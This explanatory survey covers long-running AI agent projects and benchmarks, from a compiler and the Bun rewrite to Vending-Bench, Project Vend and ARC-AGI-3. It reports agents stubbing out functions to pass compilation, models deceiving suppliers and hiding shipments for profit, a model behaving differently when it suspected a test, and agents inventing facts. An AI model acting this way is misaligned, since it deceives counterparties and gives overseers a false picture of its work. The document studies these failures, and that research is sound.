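Without tests, an agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time has practically no chance of finishing a 10,000-step project without a mistake. If it tests its work every 50 steps and redoes any piece that fails, it gets 78% of the pieces right at the first attempt and needs about 12,800 steps in all, 28% more than a perfect run. If it tests only every 500 steps, it gets 8% right at the first attempt and needs about 123,000 steps.

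A compiler suits this approach because C has many separate features and large test suites already exist for them. Each failing test gives an agent a small task and quick feedback on whether its fix worked. The work is also easy to share, since 16 agents can work on 16 different failures.

The calculation assumes that the tests catch every mistake. If they missed 10% of the faulty pieces in the example with 50-step intervals, the finished program would contain five or six undetected faults on average. Even a 1% miss rate would leave at least one fault 43% of the time. Carlini warns that the tests must be nearly perfect, because otherwise the agents will solve the wrong problem.

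It also assumes that finished pieces keep working. Near the end of the project, the agents frequently broke existing features when they added new ones. Carlini responded by adding stricter automatic checks that every change had to pass before entering the shared code.

The Linux kernel caused a different problem, because building it is effectively one enormous test. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini, rather than the agents, found a way to divide the work. He used GCC, an established C compiler, as a reference. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel failed, the fault involved those files, and further rounds could narrow it down. The agents could then fix different bugs in different files. Some files failed only in combination,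 so a further search was needed to find the pairs responsible.

### What the compiler could and could not do

The compiler built a bootable Linux 6.9 for three families of processor. It also compiled large programs such as the database PostgreSQL and the video software FFmpeg, and the game Doom. It passed 99% of most compiler test suites. The agents had no internet access and used only Rust's standard library, although the model had presumably learned about existing compilers in training. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had produced a compiler that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project.

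The compiler could not replace GCC. It failed to compile some programs, and the code it generated was less efficient than what GCC produces with all its optimisations turned off, even though one agent had the job of improving that code. The compiler's own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were still unreliable.

The agents' compiler could not make the 16-bit code that starts Linux on x86 processors small enough. That code can be at most 32 kilobytes, but the compiler's version was over 60, so it called GCC for that part. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these limitations but didn't fully succeed, because new features and repairs kept breaking existing features. He concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do.

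### MirrorCode: rebuilding a program without seeing its code

MirrorCode tests whether one agent can do similar work without a person improving the tests while it works. METR funded the benchmark and developed it with Epoch AI (Rein, 2026). The agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation, some example tests and a copy that it can run but not read. It can give that copy any input and see the output, much as Carlini's agents could compare their compiler with GCC.

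A task counts as solved only if the new program produces exactly the same output as the original on every one of hundreds or thousands of tests. The agent never sees some of these tests (34% on average), so it cannot succeed by storing the expected answers. The 25 target programs include bioinformatics tools, programming-language interpreters and compression software.

Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch thinks an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, just short of the formal standard. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led the benchmark in June with 56%, but that every model failed the most complex programs. The title refers to a single run that cost $2,600.

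The targets are open-source programs, so models may have memorised some of their code. Epoch found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed to rebuild others that did. Memorisation therefore probably does not explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

Even the low end of Epoch's estimate, two weeks of human work, is much longer than the 12-hour time horizon that METR had estimated for Opus 4.6. But a MirrorCode agent can settle almost any question about what its program should do by running the original, an advantage few programmers have when they build something new.

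Breaking into a simulated company network is another long task with a checkable goal. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra completed the UK AI Security Institute's hardest exercise of this kind in all 12 runs. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the institute had disabled the model's safeguards, so the results do not reflect how the public version behaves.

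### Bun: a million lines in 11 days, and 14 weeks to a release

A larger project, a rewrite of Bun, reached users in August 2026. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Anthropic bought it in December 2025 and uses it in Claude Code, its coding agent. In May 2026, Bun's founder, Jarred Sumner, used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. They added more than a million lines in 11 days. Sumner estimates in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that a small team would have needed a year. At the prices Anthropic charges customers, the work would have cost about $165,000.

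For each piece of code, one agent wrote the translation, two looked for reasons it would not work, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers received only the changed code, without the writer's reasoning. None of the program worked at first, but the Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then used Bun's existing test suite, which did not depend on the language Bun was written in. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

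Sumner supervised for most of the 11 days. He began by discussing translation rules with Claude for three hours and running a trial on three of the 1,448 files. When the agents started undoing one another's work with Git commands, he banned those commands. Some agents also got code to compile by replacing faulty functions with empty stand-ins instead of fixing them. Sumner told the reviewers to reject such workarounds, and the problem stopped within hours.

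Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, criticised Bun's engineering in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026). If the tests were good enough to validate a million lines that no person had reviewed, Kelley asked, why had they missed so many bugs in the old version? The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported this objection in *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026). The objection is fair for any behaviour the tests do not cover. The Russian report *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026) mentions 19 known cases in which the new version broke something that had worked, though the developers say they have fixed them all. Rust's compiler also adds a check that the old code lacked, rejecting many memory errors before the program runs. However, about 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler cannot give the same guarantees.

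Writing the code was also only part of the job. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, noted on 27 July that the rewrite was still unreleased and that open change proposals from the project's bot had grown from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days. Bun (2026) announced the stable version on 20 August, 14 weeks after the new code entered the main repository. According to Sumner's post, quoted by Willison (2026) in *8th July 2026*, Claude Code had already been using the new code since June and "barely anyone noticed".

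Bun's agents wrote about ten times as much code as Carlini's, but they probably had less to plan. They could follow the old program file by file, whereas a MirrorCode agent has to design the whole structure itself.

Some recent projects have no original to copy. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes how OpenAI built the advertising product for ChatGPT with coding agents and no human-written code. The team used several layers of tests, and its engineers managed the agents, which sometimes produced poor code or took unsafe actions. In *AI is building me a web browser*, Rašić (2026) reports that after seven weeks of largely autonomous work, the browser Claude was building could display a post on X.

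### Why teams check less than single agents

Dividing work among agents can leave none of them responsible for the whole. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single Claude agents with teams of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to no more than $1,000 per patient.

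The agents could not meet both the safety goal and the savings goal, so they had to choose between them. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the program had to treat at least 27 to meet the safety goal. At $4,000 for each treated patient and $500 for each of the others, the average cost would be at least $1,445 per patient.

Teams chose much less safely than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams, and with Opus 4.7 it was 36 points lower. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points, so the gap does not simply grow with a model's ability.

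Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, and therefore to discover that it missed sick patients. Those that did discover this were less likely to try to fix it, often because the fault lay outside their own part. Across the five models, single agents caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams did. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. The same behaviour explained the gap in the news task less well.

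Several obvious remedies were unreliable. Having agents review one another's work did not consistently help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Telling every programmer that they were personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not consistently help either, and a group chat helped only some models. Giving one programmer responsibility for the safety of the complete program, with permission to change any file, increased the share of caught cases by 26 percentage points over an ordinary team. Adding a document from the manager setting out the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points. The document seems to have worked by making agents more cautious, since on its own it did not make them test more.

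The study covered only Claude models, and another Claude model judged which agents had tested what. But its results fit the two large software projects. Bun's reviewers were good at finding faults in individual changes, where the old code showed the right behaviour. To check the program as a whole, Sumner and Carlini relied on tests that ran whether or not any agent took responsibility for them. The sepsis teams had to choose to run such a test, and often no agent did.

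## Vending-Bench and Project Vend: running a small shop for months

Carlini's compiler agents could start each session fresh because failing tests showed them what still needed fixing. But an agent that runs a shop has to keep track of what it has ordered, what the stock cost and what it has promised customers. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, has tested whether agents can do this since 2025, first in a simulation and then in real shops.

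### A business made of easy decisions

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 to run a simulated vending machine, with a fee of $2 a day. The agent searches the web for products and wholesalers, then orders by email. Another language model writes the wholesalers' replies using real information about the companies. The goods reach a storeroom a few days later. A second AI agent, standing in for a human helper, follows the main agent's instructions to stock the machine, set prices and collect cash.

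The program uses a formula to calculate what customers buy. Each product has a reference price, usual sales and an elasticity, which is how strongly its sales respond to price. With an elasticity of −2, for example, charging $2.20 for a drink with a reference price of $2.00 would cut its sales by 20%. The program then adjusts for the weekday, season, weather and range of products, and adds some randomness.

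A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes its cash, the money still in the machine and the unsold stock valued at wholesale prices.

None of these decisions is hard. A model that can write a good order on day 1 should be able to write one on day 100, so the difficulty of individual tasks would not explain a collapse in performance. The test was meant to isolate coherence, the ability to keep acting sensibly over a long run. The agent could process only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it could store notes in a scratchpad, a set of labelled entries and a database searchable by meaning.

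Across five runs per model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, OpenAI's o3-mini with $907, and GPT-4o with $335, which was less than it started with. A person new to the task reached $844 in one five-hour session, but had only 67 simulated days to earn money, fewer than the longest-running agents had.

Claude's results varied widely between runs. In its best run, it tracked the sales of each product and found that weekends were busier. But it made money in only three of the five runs, and in the worst it sold nothing.

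### How one run collapsed

Claude's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. It went wrong as follows:

1. The agent ordered stock and received an expected delivery date.
2. It assumed too early that the goods had arrived and told its helper to stock the machine. The helper reported an error because the goods were not there.
3. The agent looked for someone to report a system failure to, and emailed an executive team that did not exist.
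4. It also misremembered the rules, believing that ten days without sales would end the business. It announced that it was closing.
5. When the $2 fee continued, it reported a financial crime to the FBI.
6. The program repeatedly prompted it to continue. It replied that the business was dead, and did no more work in the remaining 685 messages.

When the agent gave up, it still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days. It could have solved the original problem by checking the storeroom again later.

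The same mistake about deliveries started many of the other failures. In o3-mini's worst run, the model then wrote that it was moving to the next day without using the tool to do so, and was stuck for about 1,300 messages. In one of the rare recoveries, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure, but hundreds of messages later it noticed the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

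### Why a full context window is not the explanation

The models' decline does not seem to be caused by the growing amount of text they have to process. If it were, their performance should drop while the context window is filling up. But Claude's window was full after 51 days on average, and its sales stopped after 102. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling after 8 days, long before its window would normally have been full. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

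This rules out the context window filling up as the sole cause of the failures. Memory may still have contributed, since an agent could lose a supplier's terms or a rule weeks later, when they dropped out of the window. The comparison is also a weak test because it uses averages for only nine models.

Keeping bad information in the context window may do more harm than losing good information from it. Sinha and colleagues found that models made more errors when the record of their earlier turns contained errors. In Claude's failed run, each email it wrote about the supposed emergency became part of the record it used to write the next one.

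GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token context window than with a 10,000-token one. It used its notes about equally in both cases, so it did not compensate for the smaller window by writing more down. Claude wrote a long summary in its scratchpad every day but never reread one, although writing them may have helped it reason. The human player wrote down suppliers' addresses and account numbers. Notes can replace memory only if the agent records what it will need and looks it up when needed.

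### Vending-Bench 2: a full year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year unless the agent goes bankrupt. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices or try to substitute different goods, and the honest ones also bargain. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can close, and customers can demand refunds at any time. The agent also gets better tools for notes and reminders. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, excluding the value of unsold stock.

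The table compares recent scores with Andon Labs' estimate that good play would earn about $63,000, as reported on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page. Andon Labs calculated this figure by assuming a profit of $206 a day for 302 days, rather than by having a person play the game.

| Model | Average balance after one year | Share of estimate for good play |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
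| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

The best models have largely overcome the loss of coherence that the original test was built to measure. Andon Labs reports that they use their tools at a steady rate all year. They also obtain stock cheaply by bargaining persistently or finding better suppliers, so the test now measures business skill more than coherence. The record has risen by about $822 a month and at that pace would take almost five more years to reach $63,000.

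Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th, although it is among the best models on Epoch AI's general index. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, it placed orders too small for wholesale prices, bargained weakly and paid 40% more than necessary for the same goods. It also recognised the test and remembered details of the demand formula from the original paper. When a supplier closed or a customer complained, it suspected a set-up. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of the low score. The result may also partly reflect how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

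Some of the other models earned part of their money dishonestly. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged about 21% less than it had actually paid. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it was never charged for. Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds. The models had been told that only the final balance would count. But by Andon Labs' account, GPT-6 Astra outscored all three without lying, so a high score does not require deception.

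The final balance does not show which of these cases occurred. *AutoVend* (2026), a later test of agents running vending operations at several sites, argues more generally that final results reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

### Claude's first shop

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payments. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and played the wholesaler. Claudius also had tools for keeping notes.

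Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, and it refused requests for harmful ones. But it lost money, for reasons a human shopkeeper would mostly have avoided:

- When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would keep the request in mind.
- It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and sold them at a loss.
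- For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that it had invented.
- It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a refrigerator where staff could take the same drink for free, and continued after a customer pointed this out.

Claudius also gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. An employee questioned its 25% discount for Anthropic staff, since they made up about 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. It either did not record the lesson in its notes or did not act on it.

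On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When staff objected, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes an imaginary meeting at which security explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and went back to normal. Anthropic does not know what started the confusion or exactly how it ended.

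### What made the second phase profitable

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that a second phase largely eliminated the weeks in which the shop lost money. Several things had changed at once in that phase, and the business had also expanded to New York and London.

| Change | Kind | What Anthropic observed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5 | Model | Better business overall, but no separate measurement |
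| Visible purchase costs, customer records, a web browser and reminders | Tools | Product research tools "helped a lot" |
| A required check of price and delivery time before each quote | Procedure | One of the most effective changes; prices and waiting times became more realistic |
| An AI "CEO" to set targets and approve decisions | Supervision by AI | About 80% fewer discounts, but three times as many refunds |
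| A second agent for custom clothing and gifts | Division of work | Many profitable products |
| People who approved purchases and stepped in | Supervision by people | Still necessary |

It is unclear from Anthropic's results how much of the improvement came from the model, because the changes overlapped and the employees who were its customers also grew tired of pressing for discounts. Comparisons are cleaner in Vending-Bench 2, where every model gets the same tools. Grok 4.3 ended the year with $35 and Grok 4.7 with $10,537, so a better model can make a large difference on its own. According to technews (2026), in *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*, Andon Labs also attributes the success of its real vending machines to better models, which could run them at a profit by the end of 2025.

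Tools and procedures probably explain why particular mistakes disappeared. An agent that can always see what an item cost is less likely to sell it at a loss, and one that has to check delivery times is less likely to invent them. Anthropic compares such procedures to institutional memory. Unlike notes, they don't depend on the agent remembering to consult them.

The AI manager was much less useful. It approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it sometimes spent the night exchanging messages with Claudius about "eternal transcendence". It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic suspects that the business became profitable despite the AI manager.

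The agents could still be fooled after all these changes. Both were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead, until an employee mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also accepted an unsupported claim about a vote and announced that an employee had become the company's actual CEO. Wall Street Journal reporters then tested the system in their own office, where one of them produced forged documents in which a board suspended the AI manager's authority and all profit-making sales. The machine gave away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Anthropic attributes much of this to training that makes models eager to help, which suits a chatbot better than a business under pressure from its customers.

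The agents also relied on people for physical work. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven vending machines in offices. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the agents made all the business decisions, while Andon Labs staff helped with ordering and restocking for a fee.

### A shop and a café with rent to pay

In April 2026 Andon Labs gave agents control of two larger businesses, a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market and a café in Stockholm. The café's agent, Mona, received a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) gave an enthusiastic account in May. But technews reports that by September both businesses were losing money because of high rents and human staff costs. Andon Labs says the agents' work improves with each new model and expects both businesses to become profitable eventually.

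In August, the shop's Claude-based agent, Luna, decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. People reviewed the decision and carried it out. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote and had to be reminded of it. Claudius, which used a much weaker model, had the same trouble with discounts a year earlier. Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*, adds that the case shows how agents struggle to act without a direct prompt.

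Andon Labs' newest test, *Make Me a Million-Bench*, lets agents choose their own businesses and run them in the real world. Eight of the companies listed on its page, including a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes, had made 11 sales and lost $1,142 in total. New businesses often lose money at first, so these figures are weak evidence of how the companies will do later. But finding something people want to buy is clearly harder for the agents than restocking a machine that already has customers.

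### Persistence when the rules stay the same

A profitable year in Vending-Bench 2 is good evidence of persistence. The agent takes thousands of actions towards one goal, recovers from late deliveries and does not decide to close the business without good reason. No model could do this reliably in early 2025.

It is weaker evidence of planning, because much of the year consists of the same routine. Once an agent has found a good supplier and sensible prices, it can keep checking the stock, reordering and refilling the machine. Disruptions are of a few known kinds, and customers respond to prices the same way all year. The task is therefore more like copying customer records than like a project in which each stage changes what the next one requires.

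The agent is also given its goal, as a number it can look up at any time. A real owner would want profit too, but would also care about obeying the law, treating staff fairly and being able to deal with the same suppliers next year. Opus 5.5's false price history may have improved its balance, but a real business that did the same could lose its reputation.

A long run is also weak evidence of initiative. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee, GPT-4o mini did not sell more and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day. An agent can make a profit without lasting learning in the model, because good notes can be enough.

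The manager of a real shop may also have to question whether the business is viable. If Andon Market's rent is more than a shop of its kind can earn there, careful ordering will not make it profitable, and a good manager would suggest moving or closing. A Vending-Bench agent never has to consider this, because its location is fixed and costs only $2 a day.

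## SIMA 2 and ARC-AGI-3: acting in unfamiliar games

The first message to a Vending-Bench agent explains its task and how Andon Labs will score it. An agent in a video game may start with less information. SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, plays 3D games it has never seen, but a user tells it what to do. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, has no instructions, so an agent must also work out what counts as winning.

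### Teaching Gemini to use a keyboard and mouse

Google DeepMind (2024) introduced the first SIMA, an agent that follows instructions in many games. It handled short commands such as "Go to the campfire", but it could not write text or reason about its actions. SIMA 2 is built on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's language model. It sees the same video frames as a human player and gets no hidden data from the game (SIMA Team, 2025). It writes its actions as text in a fixed format, and a program converts them into key presses, mouse clicks and mouse movements. It can also reason in text. When a user told it to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it inferred that the user meant the red house and walked there.

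Gemini could hardly play at all without special training. Across the ten environments later used for training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the tasks and the larger Gemini Pro 7.0%. The team therefore trained Flash-Lite in two stages:

- In the imitation stage, it learned mainly from recordings of people playing. In some sessions one person gave live instructions and another carried them out, so each instruction really did cause the actions that followed it. Gemini Pro added written reasoning and dialogue to a small number of good recordings.
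- In the reinforcement learning stage, it attempted tasks that each had a starting point, an instruction and an automatic check.

Training on games can make a language model forget other things, so the team mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data. SIMA 2 still lost 8% of the original model's score on a programming test, 15% on mathematics and 20% on science questions. The science loss seems too large to call modest, as the team does, especially for an agent that relies on general knowledge in new games.

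### Familiar games and new ones

In the environments it had trained on, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as SIMA 1 and came close to experienced human players. The time limits helped it in the comparison with humans, because some tasks allowed only three seconds and people often ran out of time. It was weaker at combat and gathering resources.

The team also tested it in two games that it had kept out of training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft.

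| Game | SIMA 1 | SIMA 2 | People new to the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASKA | Mostly only the simplest tasks, such as opening the map | More than 10 percentage points above SIMA 1 | About 32% on 25 tasks |
| Minecraft | Completed 2 kinds of task | Completed 26 of 50 kinds of task; success rate more than 10 points above SIMA 1 | About 19% on 16 tasks |

SIMA 2 attempted each kind of task from 15 different starting points and did not always succeed, so the figure of 26 out of 50 is not a success rate of 52%. The human figures cover only first attempts on a sample of the tasks, because people learned the games within two or three tasks and were then no longer beginners. SIMA 2's weights stayed fixed during the test. People tended to fail by running out of time, and SIMA 2 by exploring badly.

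SIMA 2 generalised better than its predecessor, and better than Gato, which needed demonstrations of a new Atari game before it could play. Some of this comes from Gemini's knowledge of the web, which contains a great deal about Minecraft. ASKA is a cleaner test because it only became available in 2024. In The Gunk, another unfamiliar game, SIMA 2 read the on-screen words "ABSORB" and "HOLD" and worked out that it should hold down the mouse button to use a suction tool. With a person instructing it along the way, it got through the first 15 to 20 minutes of that game.

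Julian Togelius, who studies AI and games at New York University, called the result interesting and described real-time play from images alone as "hard mode", according to NYU's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. He said of the agent's prospects in robotics that the real world was "both harder and easier than video games".

### Practising on tasks that another model sets

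Recording people in every new game would be slow, so the SIMA Team also had the agent practise in ASKA without human demonstrations. One round works as follows:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current state of the game and sets a task that the agent can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts the task.
3. Another Gemini model watches the video and scores it from 0 to 100, with marks for completing the task and for avoiding unnecessary actions. A score of 50 counts as success.
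4. The team trains SIMA 2 on the scored attempts, and the task setter concentrates on skills that are still weak.

The team first tried this with a fixed list of tasks, such as gathering berries and putting out a campfire. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of the tasks, but after several rounds it succeeded at all of them, and its average score exceeded that of people who had played ASKA for hours. However, the same Gemini judge supplied both the rewards and the final scores, so SIMA 2 may partly have learned what the judge scored highly. The team had reduced this risk by adjusting the judge's instructions until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

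Better evidence comes from the full version, in which Gemini chose the tasks. After the agent had practised, a person guided it with instructions through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than SIMA 2 had before practising. In another experiment, the agent practised in city scenes from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive worlds. It then did better on most tasks in natural landscapes too.

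SIMA 2 still has trouble with very long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether the goal has been reached. Its memory is short because a long context window would make it respond too slowly. As a partial remedy, the team had Gemini Pro watch the game at a slower pace, keep a running summary and give SIMA 2 instructions. With this help, SIMA 2 built a campfire from a diagram. It also still struggles with precise control and with interpreting complicated 3D scenes. Google DeepMind still lists SIMA 2 as the version on its projects page.

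### Games without instructions

A person or Gemini told SIMA 2 what to aim for, but ARC-AGI-3 gives agents no such help. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation describes 135 small games, with 25 public, 55 for testing commercial models and 55 for a competition. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player may be able to press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reactions are no advantage.

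The games rely only on ideas that people acquire very early, such as the idea that objects persist and can collide. They contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game has several levels. The first is easy and introduces the basic interaction, and later levels add elements that the player has to combine with the old ones. Pressing keys at random wins the first level of one game, ls20, about once in 355 attempts. For later levels, the designers ran up to a million random steps to check that luck alone would not be enough to win.

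In the game tu93, the player has to get through a maze that contains guards and moving patrols. The player is not told what the coloured shapes are, and has to learn which one it controls, what blocks its way and what is dangerous. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how OpenAI's model played this game when it could write and run code. The model first wrote a program to find routes through the maze. It then wrote a second program with rules for combat and a third that modelled how the patrols move. A fourth program compared the model's predictions with what happened, so that it could correct its understanding of the game.

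Astra did something similar by writing notes instead of code. In the game s5i5, the player clicks on controls that lengthen, shorten or rotate coloured parts of a mechanism. By the eighth level, Astra had recorded the position of each control and the current length of the parts in its own compact notation. It also used this notation to plan moves, such as extending one part to length 3, shortening another to 2 and then shortening the first to 1.

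Astra had to learn the rules from a few hundred frames at most, whereas MuZero had learned each Atari game from billions.

### Scoring agents by how few actions they need

ARC-AGI-3 measures how much experience an agent needs, by counting its actions. Reasoning and tool calls don't count. If an agent completes level *l* in *a* actions and the human baseline is *h*, its score for the level is

*S*ₗ = min( 1.15, (*h* / *a*)² ).

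The square penalises waste heavily. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs five times as many gets 4%. Uncompleted levels score zero. Later levels count for more, and for a game with *n* levels, of which the agent completes the first *k*, the score is

*E* = min( Σₗ₌₁ᵏ *l*, Σₗ₌₁ᵏ *l* · *S*ₗ ) / Σₗ₌₁ⁿ *l*.

Suppose an agent completes three of five levels, taking twice the baseline number of actions on each. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3) × 0.25 / 15, or 10%. If it matched the baseline, it would score 40%, the maximum for three levels. The overall score is the average across games.

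The baseline comes from 486 members of the public, who tried 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people attempted each game, usually for less than ten minutes. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the people who completed it.

ARC Prize states that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of its ten testers completed every level, so a typical person could not necessarily solve them all. The baseline for each level also excludes people who gave up on it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses the public game logs to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which puts a score of 100% well above ordinary human performance.

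### From below 1% to 100% in nine months

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no leading model scored more than 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 attempts by these two models from that spring. The models often abandoned a correct idea about the rules or held on to a wrong one. One common failure was "True Local Effect, False World Model", in which a model recognized the immediate effect of an action but misunderstood how the game worked.

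Scores then rose very quickly. ARC Prize now tests models in two ways. The standard harness, which is the closest to a bare model, uses a short general prompt, adds no tools and carries forward only the notes the model keeps. The *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains that the provider adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses the history when it gets long. Neither contains strategies for the games. The December figures in the table come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

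| Model | Results from | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported |

The best agents also play efficiently. With the provider adapter and its highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Models generally play about as efficiently as people if they understand a game's rules, and make no progress if they don't. ARC Prize had expected even agents that solved a game to need much more exploration than people.

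### Whether exploration is a missing part of agency

The ARC Prize Foundation divides the intelligence an agent needs into four parts: exploring, building a model of the environment, setting goals, and planning and carrying out actions. It argues that most tests cover only some of these. In OSWorld, the instruction describes the result the user wants, and METR's tasks are precisely specified. In both, someone has already found out what is possible and decided what is worth doing, so a system could score highly without being able to do either itself. In most real situations, an agent has to act to get the information it needs. If agency means pursuing goals through one's own actions, an agent that cannot find out what its actions do, or what goals it could pursue, lacks an important part of it.

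The argument is convincing about exploration. SIMA 2 often failed because it explored badly, and the tool-using agents in the formal planning tests tended to act without looking first. The models of spring 2026 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 even though they could already write large programs and solve Blocksworld problems.

ARC-AGI-3 is less convincing as a test of setting goals. The official prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The agent has to work out what counts as winning, but a designer has already decided that, and moving to a new level confirms each success. The agent is therefore inferring someone else's goal. This skill is useful because users often leave out part of what they want, but it differs from deciding what would be worth doing.

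The results since September have also weakened the claim that agents lack the ability to explore. The best agents can now explore a small, unfamiliar world and work out its purpose without a special mechanism for doing so. The agent in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, tests its ideas about the rules with short series of actions and records the confirmed and rejected ones in files. It uses an openly available model with no separately trained exploration strategy, and scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard.

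ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the real world. An office worker who experiments may annoy a client or lose a file, and will not always learn which action caused the problem. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to release a successor to ARC-AGI-3 in early 2027 that tests whether AI systems can come up with new ideas.

### Whether the format favours people

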